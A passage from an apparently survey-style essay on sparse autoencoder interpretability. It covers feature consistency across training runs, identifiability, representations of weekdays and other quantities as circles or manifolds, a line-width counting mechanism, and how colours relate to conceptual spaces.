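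Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They report agreement of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model's activations, and argue that researchers can achieve consistency with the right design and training. But their figure is the average cosine similarity between matched decoder directions, not the share of latents above a cut-off. If 60% of latents matched at 0.97 and the other 40% at 0.55, the average would also be about 0.80. The two results therefore differ less than they appear to.

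The amount of training data matters more for agreement than for reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million activations reconstructed them nearly as well as the full run did, but only 2% of latents passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test. With 50 million, 29% passed.

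Agreement looks much better without the cosine cut-off. With 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents. But this is a weak test. In one such pair, from another type of autoencoder, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print also have the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

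### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Two runs are too few to distinguish a latent that nearly always reappears from one that reappears half the time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Dividing that count by 95 estimates the probability that the latent will reappear in a new run.

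A latent counts as stable if this probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The average probability was about 0.75, so a typical pair of runs agreed on roughly three quarters of latents. This is higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the test is easier because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a partner.

The next table shows how the results depend on the type of autoencoder. In JumpReLU autoencoders, each latent learns its own threshold for firing.

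| Type | Active latents per token | Variation reconstructed | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The ReLU version is the most stable but leaves the most variation unexplained. For TopK, better reconstruction also comes with less stability, but the JumpReLU result shows that this trade-off isn't strict.

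Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Stable latents are typically described as responding to reflexive pronouns, or to "no longer" and similar negations, while many unstable latents seem to respond to fragments of spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones.

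The unstable latents also matter less to the network's output. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions that left out some latents. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still harmed next-word prediction much more.

### Two bases for one plane

An unstable latent may be missing from other dictionaries because they describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose that part is a plane. One dictionary has latents along a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and another has them along b₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). Each pair is a basis for the plane, so every point in the plane is a weighted sum of the two directions in either pair.

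| Activation | Values of a₁ and a₂ | Values of b₁ and b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 2.12 and 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and 1 × 0.71 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three activations perfectly but group them differently. The latent for a₁ fires on the first two activations, and the latent for b₂ fires on the last two. A researcher who read the inputs that activate each latent would give the two latents different names.

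Sparsity might favour one dictionary over the other. If most activations were like (0, 1), the first dictionary would need fewer active latents. But if the activations are spread evenly over the angles between (1, 1) and (0, 1), the two dictionaries are mirror images and neither needs fewer active latents, so which one training finds depends on where it started.

The matching rule can also hide this difference. The cosines between a₁ and b₁ and between a₂ and b₂ are both 0.707, so both latents would narrowly pass a cut-off of 0.7 and count as recurring.

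Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. So features that exist in the data can be unstable across runs because they share a small subspace.

GPT-2 shows signs of the same thing. The directions of the unstable latents occupied an effective 59–65% of the full number of dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions among one run's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs recover a common subspace but divide it differently.

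This is good evidence for a shared region, but the region is large. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of the squared length of a random direction. The unstable latents might also lie in several small subspaces, each with its own preferred division, and this analysis wouldn't separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

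### A definition of identifiability

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask what it would take for independent runs to agree. Let D and D′ be the dictionaries from two runs, and f(x) and f′(x) the lists of latent values they give for input x. The autoencoder is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, a single matching Π makes both differences small:

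‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

Π can reorder the latents and reverse their signs. The bounds ε_z and ε_D set how close the agreement has to be, so the definition is strict only if they are small. The definition doesn't depend on the network's true features, so researchers can test whether it holds without knowing them.

The first condition is needed because two runs can have the same dictionary and still use it differently. If one dictionary contains all four directions from the plane and two latents can be active at once, one encoder could describe (1, 2) with a₁ and a₂ and another with b₁ and b₂, both exactly. Nelson and colleagues use a similar dictionary to prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable latent values. For a named category, the values matter at least as much as the direction, because they determine which inputs belong to it.

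They identify three properties of ordinary autoencoders that get in the way, and propose a change for each:

- Latents can't be negative, so dictionaries contain pairs of opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues keep the k values that are largest in size and allow them to be negative.
- Directions that are active together can be nearly dependent, as in the plane. An extra penalty pushes the directions of the 2k highest-scoring latents closer to right angles.
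- The encoder is too simple to find the best sparse description. They replace it with one that revises its answer over five steps.

The second change is meant to make ‖Dz‖² close to ‖z‖² for combinations of latents that actually occur. The four directions in the plane are far from meeting this condition, because subtracting one description of (1, 2) from the other gives a non-zero list z with Dz = 0.

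Nelson and colleagues prove that if two autoencoders meet this condition and have low reconstruction error, and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries and values must nearly agree. While formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it. Another assumption requires that, for every latent, two inputs can share that latent and no other. Like the atomic theory, this assumption fails when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S.

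The next table shows how closely the runs agreed. The first number in each cell is the average cosine between matched directions. The second is the overlap between the sets of active latents, where 1 means the runs always used the same latents. DINOv2 is a vision model, and the artificial data have 4,096 known features with random directions.

| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
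| Ordinary TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| Also with the new penalty | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| Also with the new encoder | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

On the artificial data, the full remedy works almost perfectly. This comparison somewhat disadvantages ordinary TopK, because the data's features can have negative strengths, which TopK's latents can't represent directly. On the real networks, the full remedy gives the best reconstruction but the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training runs get stuck in different solutions.

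The results for Pythia also show that two runs can have a high average cosine and still differ in which latents are active. Ordinary TopK scores 0.81 for directions, about the same as in the study by Song and colleagues, but its overlap is 0.40. At that overlap, when each run has 40 latents active on a token, only about 23 of them correspond.

### When an adjective changes the noun's latents

The set of active latents can be unstable even without retraining. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026) tested this by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect "shovel" in "This is a yellow shovel" to activate the same latents as in "This is a shovel", plus some for yellow.

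When up to five adjectives were added to each of 200 nouns, typically 20–60% of the latents active on the noun alone stopped firing on it, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. This happened in dictionaries that don't fix the number of active latents, so new latents weren't simply displacing old ones to stay within a limit.

The network sometimes still contained the missing information. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, about 60% of the lost latents fired when the researchers applied the same encoder to earlier layers. For most of these, the score on the noun had fallen to near zero rather than far below it. Absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one, could explain part of the loss, but dictionaries designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern.

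Here the dictionary and the network stay the same and only the input changes, so this is a different problem from seed dependence. It still affects what we can conclude from a recurring direction, because a "tool" latent might come back in every run and yet stop firing when the tool is yellow. But the network may really process "shovel" differently after "yellow", in which case the change in latents would be correct and the expectation about shovels would be wrong.

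### Three readings of the disagreement

One reading is that there is no fact about which categories a network has. Paulo and Belrose lean toward this view and recommend treating the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Barez and colleagues likewise advise researchers to present latents as one valid approximation among several. The interpretable orphans and the lower agreement between larger dictionaries both support this reading.

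But it can't easily explain the latents that do recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. So the recurrence depends on something the trained network learned, not just on the autoencoder. Automatic descriptions of the untrained network's latents could still score highly, however. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, also warn that high description scores don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found features the network learned and uses.

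Another possibility is that the categories are real but the autoencoders find them imperfectly. Runs can disagree even when the data has a definite set of features. On artificial data of this kind, Nelson and colleagues found that ordinary TopK runs agreed only at 0.61, while runs of the improved method agreed almost perfectly. This reading is also consistent with the findings that more data and longer training improve agreement, and that stable latents tend to be common ones.

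But more training doesn't remove all of the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. This doesn't refute the reading, because an autoencoder can settle in a poor solution that further training doesn't correct. But the reading's defenders can't count on larger training runs to remove the remaining disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when small and large samples lead to the same dictionary. They have to assume separately that all the best solutions contain the same features, because if several dictionaries are equally good, more data won't make one better than the others.

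The remaining reading is that the subspace is real but has no preferred division. The six two-note chords were similarly ambiguous because classes for having a tone and classes for lacking one explained the similarities equally well. The overlap between the subspaces of unstable latents in GPT-2 supports this reading, and the invented data with 20 features in a plane show that the mechanism can work. But the researchers had chosen those 20 features as definite directions, so an autoencoder's failure to find a preferred division doesn't prove that none exists.

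The evidence best fits a mixture of these readings, in which the stable half of GPT-2's latents reflects something definite in the network and the unstable tenth includes both poorly recovered features and arbitrary divisions of a shared subspace. Nobody has a test that sorts individual latents into these groups.

### What agreement between runs can show

Nelson and colleagues regard agreement between runs as a bare minimum, and argue that if two runs find different mechanisms, they can't both be right. That is true if the two findings about what the network does are incompatible, but two different bases for a plane can both be right, because they describe the same activations equally well. Disagreement between runs is evidence against the claim that one particular set of latents is the only correct one.

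Agreement between runs is even harder to interpret, because the method alone can produce it. A procedure that always returned the network's individual neurons would give identical results on every run, including the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Less extreme choices can also raise agreement. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights when training TopK autoencoders on a small Pythia model. The share of live latents that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 latents active at a time, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. The remaining latents did work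 better for changing the model's output, so the penalty probably didn't keep them at random.

Starting autoencoders from the same seed can also make their latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

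Different training runs can also learn the same wrong features. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data with 100 known features. For ordinary autoencoders, the average cosine similarity was 0.57 between runs but only 0.48 between a run and the true features. They then trained a version that puts the latents in a fixed order and makes the earlier ones reconstruct the data without the later ones. Similarity between runs rose only slightly, to 0.66, but similarity to the true features rose to 0.81, so comparing runs alone would have shown little of the improvement.

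Absorption could produce this kind of shared mistake in a language model. If leaving "short" out of the S latent lowers the loss, it does so regardless of the seed, so many runs might learn the same latent with the same exception.

A natural kind in Boyd's sense needs a cause that keeps its members' shared properties together. Retraining on the same activations with the same method doesn't test for such a cause. Agreement between different methods, or between dictionaries trained on different texts, is better evidence because the runs share fewer sources of error. Neither shows whether the network processes the members in the same way.

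## Days of the week: when separate latents cover one continuous shape

A network may store a property that comes in degrees as a position along a curve, which a dictionary then splits among separate latents. Researchers call such a curved, low-dimensional shape in activation space a manifold. The standard example is the days of the week, which several language models represent in order around a circle. The example is awkward because there are only seven days, so a network could treat them as seven separate categories that happen to lie on a circle.

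### Circles of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need more than one direction. It calls such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into independent parts (such as a place's latitude and longitude) or into parts that never occur together (such as separate directions for each dog breed).

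Two directions are enough to span the plane that contains a circle, but then both latents have to fire on most of its points. With more latents, each covering part of the circle, fewer have to fire at once, so the sparsity penalty favours them. Neighbouring latents should then have similar directions, which suggests a way to find them:

1. Group latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity.
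2. Rebuild the activations using only one group's latents, skipping inputs on which none of them fires.
3. Plot the results along their principal components and look for shapes.

In GPT-2, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century, each in order. In Mistral 7B, it revealed circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first tracked how strongly the group fired, so the full shape is closer to a cone. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups by how irreducible they seemed, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They didn't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

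To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

They then changed the day represented inside the network. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle with the seven days at equal angles. To turn Monday into Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Friday. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the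 angle.

The model uses the day represented in the plane of the circle, but it doesn't necessarily add days by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 with a general mechanism for base-10 addition, then converting 14 to February. The addition doesn't use a cycle of twelve, even though the months form a circle in the model's activations.

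### Seven corners or a ring

Engels and colleagues noted that the days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. Seven points alone can't show whether the circle is continuous, so they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday, which they took as evidence that the circle represents continuous time.

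Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim reproduced this shift in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) but came to the opposite conclusion. With clock times in Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The shift also had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, which changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A change of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early", which lies outside the plane of the circle, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

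Positions between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less certain, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other day.

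In web page excerpts that ended in a day of the week, activations for the same day were so scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed this shift by replacing the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracting the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the circle, leaving seven separate clusters.

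They also moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 of the model's 32 layers. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In layer 28, close to the output, the same movement changed the output more smoothly. This may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues, who had steered a model along the circle at a late layer, reported smooth changes in behaviour.

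The steps are the weakest part of the evidence because they come partly from the days being separate words in the model's output, although fainter steps remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words. The results for clock times and ordinary text don't depend on the days being separate output words. Together, they make a strong case that Llama has seven categories for the days, and that the order around the circle reflects which days are neighbours.

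### Capture, tiling and dilution

Temperature and age are better candidates for a true continuum. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked what an autoencoder does with such properties. They start from a model of activations called an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ(mᵢ)

Here S is the small set of manifolds involved in an input, mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks fit the model exactly.

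An autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents G reconstructs every point x on it to within a small error ε:

‖x − Σ_{i∈G} zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The group may have at most k latents, where k is the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold. For a circle, k is 2. The same latents are in use all the way around the circle, and only their values change.

The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the manifold. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, each region has its own latent and the regions hardly overlap. In dilution, several redundant latents fire at every point, the set of active latents changes gradually across the manifold, and the total number of latents is far larger than k.

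For compass bearings, a captured circle has something like a north–south latent and an east–west latent, neither of which is a category of bearings. A shattered circle might have twelve latents with names such as "roughly north-east". A diluted one might have sixty latents, each with a plausible but vague name, and five or six would fire on any given bearing.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when k of the dictionary's directions span the right space, no two directions in the dictionary overlap too much, and the reconstruction error is small. However, the proof uses an idealised procedure that can give latents negative values. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so a circle around the origin needs at least three of them, or four if they come in opposite pairs.

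The data for testing the theory on known shapes came from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. The TopK autoencoders trained on this data had 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active.

The latents captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when many more were active, redundant latents fired at each point. Even the best result must have been partial, because four of these manifolds together need about ten directions on average.

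### What autoencoders did in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They did the same for ages, years, colours and several other properties. In layer 19, the activations formed smooth shapes in which similar values were close together.

They also steered the model along these shapes. They divided the temperatures into ranges, averaged the activations in each range, and moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed gradually. The effect was also smooth when they steered from Wednesday to Thursday.

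This shows that the later layers respond gradually to points in between, but not that any text produces such points. Text almost certainly does for temperature, since it can mention any number of degrees. For the days, the clusters Gupta and colleagues found suggest that steering moved the activations through regions they rarely occupy on ordinary text.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama, and none captured the manifolds compactly. For each manifold, the researchers added latents one at a time, picking those that best reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond k latents. The autoencoders had preserved the geometry but spread it over many overlapping latents, an example of dilution.

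Even when a shape is continuous, not every latent that helps to cover it is a slice of it. Some of the latents for years responded to a stretch around a particular decade, such as the 1920s and early 1930s, which looks like a slice of the timeline. Others responded to the last digit and fired every ten years. The category "years ending in 3" has exact members, but they are scattered along the whole timeline.

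Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders and found that individual directions matched poorly, although the positions that the latents jointly gave to points on a manifold matched well. This could explain some of the disagreement between training runs.

### Finding the latents that belong together

Similar directions are an unreliable sign that latents cover the same shape. Latents that capture a manifold may be at right angles to each other, and tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which latents fire together. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't. They fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

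p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after controlling for all the other latents. Captured manifolds should have mostly positive couplings, shattered ones mostly negative, and diluted ones a mixture. The method groups latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

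In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three groups clearly, while the similarity of their directions did not. Measuring how often one latent fires when another does also worked well. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

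The couplings can't show whether a group of latents divides a continuum, because we would expect strong negative couplings both between neighbouring slices and between distinct categories that rarely occur together. Latents for French, Arabic and Korean would also exclude one another, and so would latents for seven separate days. The method is useful for finding the latents to examine, but someone still has to look at what lies between them.

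### A circle covered by 4, 8 or 24 latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders only on points on a circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly, but autoencoders with 8 or 24 latents reached a slightly lower loss because each latent could cover a shorter arc.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the latents' directions have length 1 and are equally spaced. A point in line with a latent needs only that latent, at value 1. With four latents, a point halfway between two neighbouring latents needs both at 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With more latents, the neighbours' directions are closer to the point's direction, so the total is closer to 1. The table assumes perfect reconstruction with the two nearest latents.

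| Latents | Arc on which each fires | Average total value | Highest total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.006 | 1.009 |

An encoder with only one linear step can do this exactly with 4 latents but only approximately with 8 or 24. Trained autoencoders therefore have a little reconstruction error, which is offset by the lower penalty.

If the circle represented the hours of the day, each latent would cover 12 hours in the smallest dictionary, six in the next and two in the largest. One latent from each might be named "daytime", "morning" and "around three in the afternoon". These names would all be accurate, but none would correspond to a boundary in the data, because the data are spread evenly around the circle.

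The extra latents have a cost, because they are no longer available for other features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of sharing out N latents. If feature i occurs in a share pᵢ of inputs and has loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ latents, the total to minimise is

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

A discrete feature that is either absent or present at strength 1 needs only one latent, which lowers its loss from 1 to λ. Adding more latents doesn't lower that loss further, but it can keep lowering the loss for a manifold.

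With λ = 0.1, the figures in the table imply that going from 8 to 24 latents lowers the circle's loss by about 0.005, or 0.0003 per added latent. The first latent for a new discrete feature lowers that feature's loss by 0.9. Adding a latent to the circle therefore lowers total loss more only if the circle occurs at least about 3,000 times as often as the new feature. If the circle occurred on every token, a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of tokens, would still lower total loss more than another circle latent, but a latent for a feature found on one token in 10,000 would lower it less.

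Adding latents to a circle stops reducing the loss after a few dozen. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling until there were at least 10,000 latents. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and a manifold's loss with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the share of latents that go to new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation, where the only manifold was also the most common feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features because the rest of the latents went to the manifold.

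Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, and they have good reason to doubt it. When the points varied in strength as well as angle, the benefit of extra latents stopped at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. The points on GPT-2's circles also vary in strength. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a close neighbour in direction, and the nearly identical pairs they inspected each included a latent that never fired.

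But this experiment can't fully explain what real autoencoders do either. If they stopped at two latents per dimension, they would have come much closer to capturing the manifolds in Llama than Bhalla and colleagues found. Tiling clearly happens, but nobody has measured how many rare features it displaces.

### A network that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a network uses a curve as a continuous shape. When a text has lines of limited width, a language model continuing it has to predict where each line ends. In one of the paper's prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has written 42 characters of a line that can hold about 50. The next word is "aluminum", which won't fit, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" should go on the current line.

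The researchers first found ten latents that each fire over a different range of character counts in a line. One fires from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two are active at most counts, and the ranges are wider further along the line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. The ten latents reconstruct this curve well, though the reconstruction has slight kinks near each latent's direction.

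When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that represents 42 characters with the average for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. A linear fit can also recover the count from the activations, explaining 98.5% of the variation, so a good linear fit doesn't show that a network stores a quantity along a straight line.

The model uses this curve to detect when a line is about to end. It compares the current character count with the line's width, which it stores along a second curve. An attention head, a part of the network that brings information from one token to another, rotates one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then responds most strongly when only a few characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number remaining.

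If the count were stored along a single line, the head could only multiply it by the width. The product would keep rising with either number and wouldn't peak where they nearly match. Fitting 150 counts on one line would also either leave neighbouring counts too close together or require enormous values for the largest counts.

Near the output, the model represents the number of characters remaining, i, and the length of the next word, j, in nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits if i − j is at least zero, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, against 0.5 for chance. The network makes a yes-or-no decision from two graded quantities, and other latents fire only when the next word is too long.

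### Comparing numbers without the curve

A network's activations may also lie along a curve even if the network uses little of the curve's shape. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations for numbers lay along a curve, but changing an activation along a single straight direction, in which the numbers increase, was often enough to change the answer.

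The model copies the first number to the position of the second and adds the two representations:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly at right angles, so each pair of numbers has its own place in a plane. Neurons in the next part of the network compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons one layer later combine these comparisons into one. The result is a direction with two values, one for "the first is larger" and one for "the second is larger".

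An experiment shows that this result is about position. Hindupur and colleagues took activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 and put them into a prompt with 3 and 10. The model then answered 3. The transferred activations carried the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60 itself.

The neurons that compare numbers within limited ranges resemble tiles. They are part of the network itself, so a local detector isn't always an artefact of the autoencoder. Hindupur and colleagues showed that their directions are enough to change the answer, but they note that the model may have other ways to reach it.

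In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) suggest why a network might keep a curve and use only part of it. They trained a one-layer model on sequences of numbers from 1 to 1,000. At every position, the model had to output the largest number so far. This requires comparing numbers and then naming the largest.

For comparison alone, the cheapest solution is to put all the numbers on one ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. But the model has to name the number by multiplying the activation by a fixed direction for each possible answer. Moving along a ray multiplies all these scores by the same amount, so the same answer always wins. The model needs something besides the ray to tell the numbers apart. In their notation, the vector for number i is

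Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ

where p is a fixed direction, aᵢ is the position along it, and rᵢ is everything at right angles to it. In the trained model, aᵢ rises almost steadily with the number, and the remaining parts rᵢ form a curve.

To test what each part does, the researchers replaced one part of the vector for a number in a sequence with the same part from a larger number. Replacing the position along p made the model treat the original number as larger in 40% of the places where this could show, but the model gave the larger number's name less than 1% of the time. Replacing the other part made the model give the larger number's name in 92% of the relevant places and changed the comparison in fewer than 3%.

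The same shape therefore contains a graded code for order and another code for identity, and the model can use them separately. The separation is imperfect, especially for numbers close together, and a one-layer model is far simpler than Qwen. Still, this example shows that whether a network treats a property as continuous depends on the operation it is performing, so we can't tell from a curve in a plot alone.

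### Telling slices from categories

The ten latents for character count are slices of one continuous shape. Their ranges overlap, text contains examples of every count, and the reconstruction changes smoothly from one latent to the next. Counts are whole numbers, but classifiers trained on Haiku's early activations are typically wrong by about five characters, so the network blurs neighbouring counts. Gurnee and colleagues also found these latents in dictionaries of different sizes, so a latent that recurs reliably can still be a slice.

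A latent for Monday in Llama is better read as a category than as a slice of a continuous shape, because ordinary text leaves gaps between the days and points in those gaps have no known meaning. Latents for temperature and age are probably slices, since those properties vary continuously and steering has gradual effects. But Gupta and colleagues tested only the days, and nobody seems to have run all of their tests on a continuous property.

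To tell separate categories from one continuous shape, a researcher can remove any shift caused by the surrounding text, plot the values of neighbouring latents against the property, and check whether ordinary inputs fall where the latents overlap. The researcher can also change an activation gradually in an early layer and see how a much later layer responds, since steering near the output can look smooth even for separate categories. If the borders between latents move when the dictionary grows, as they do on the circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents, the borders are a product of the dictionary.

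Networks can still have discrete categories, because a continuous code at one layer can support a discrete decision at the next, as it does in both Haiku and Qwen. This doesn't make the slices themselves categories, since the category appears in the decision that the network computes from them. Nobody has found anything in Haiku that changes when a line reaches 35 or 55 characters. But whether the next word fits depends on its length and the width of the line, whatever dictionary a researcher trains.

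## Colours and image patches: categories as regions of a space

Colours vary continuously, yet people sort them into a few categories, mostly in the same way. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors explains this by treating a category as a region of a space. In his theory of conceptual spaces, set out in a 2000 book, each shade is a point, and the distance between two points measures how different the shades look.

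Colour space has three dimensions: brightness, saturation, and hue, which runs in a circle. Researchers usually build such spaces from people's similarity ratings. They arrange points in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match the ratings. Additive clustering uses the same kind of data but finds classes rather than positions.

Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. This makes categories easier to learn, because a few examples settle many other cases. Studies of colour naming also support it, according to Douven and Gärdenfors (2020), in *What Are Natural Concepts?*

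The convexity requirement excludes Quine's class of things that are at least two of red, round and wooden. A red rubber ball and a yellow wooden ball both belong to the class. The point halfway between them is an orange ball made of something between rubber and wood, which is outside the class because it is round but neither red nor wooden.

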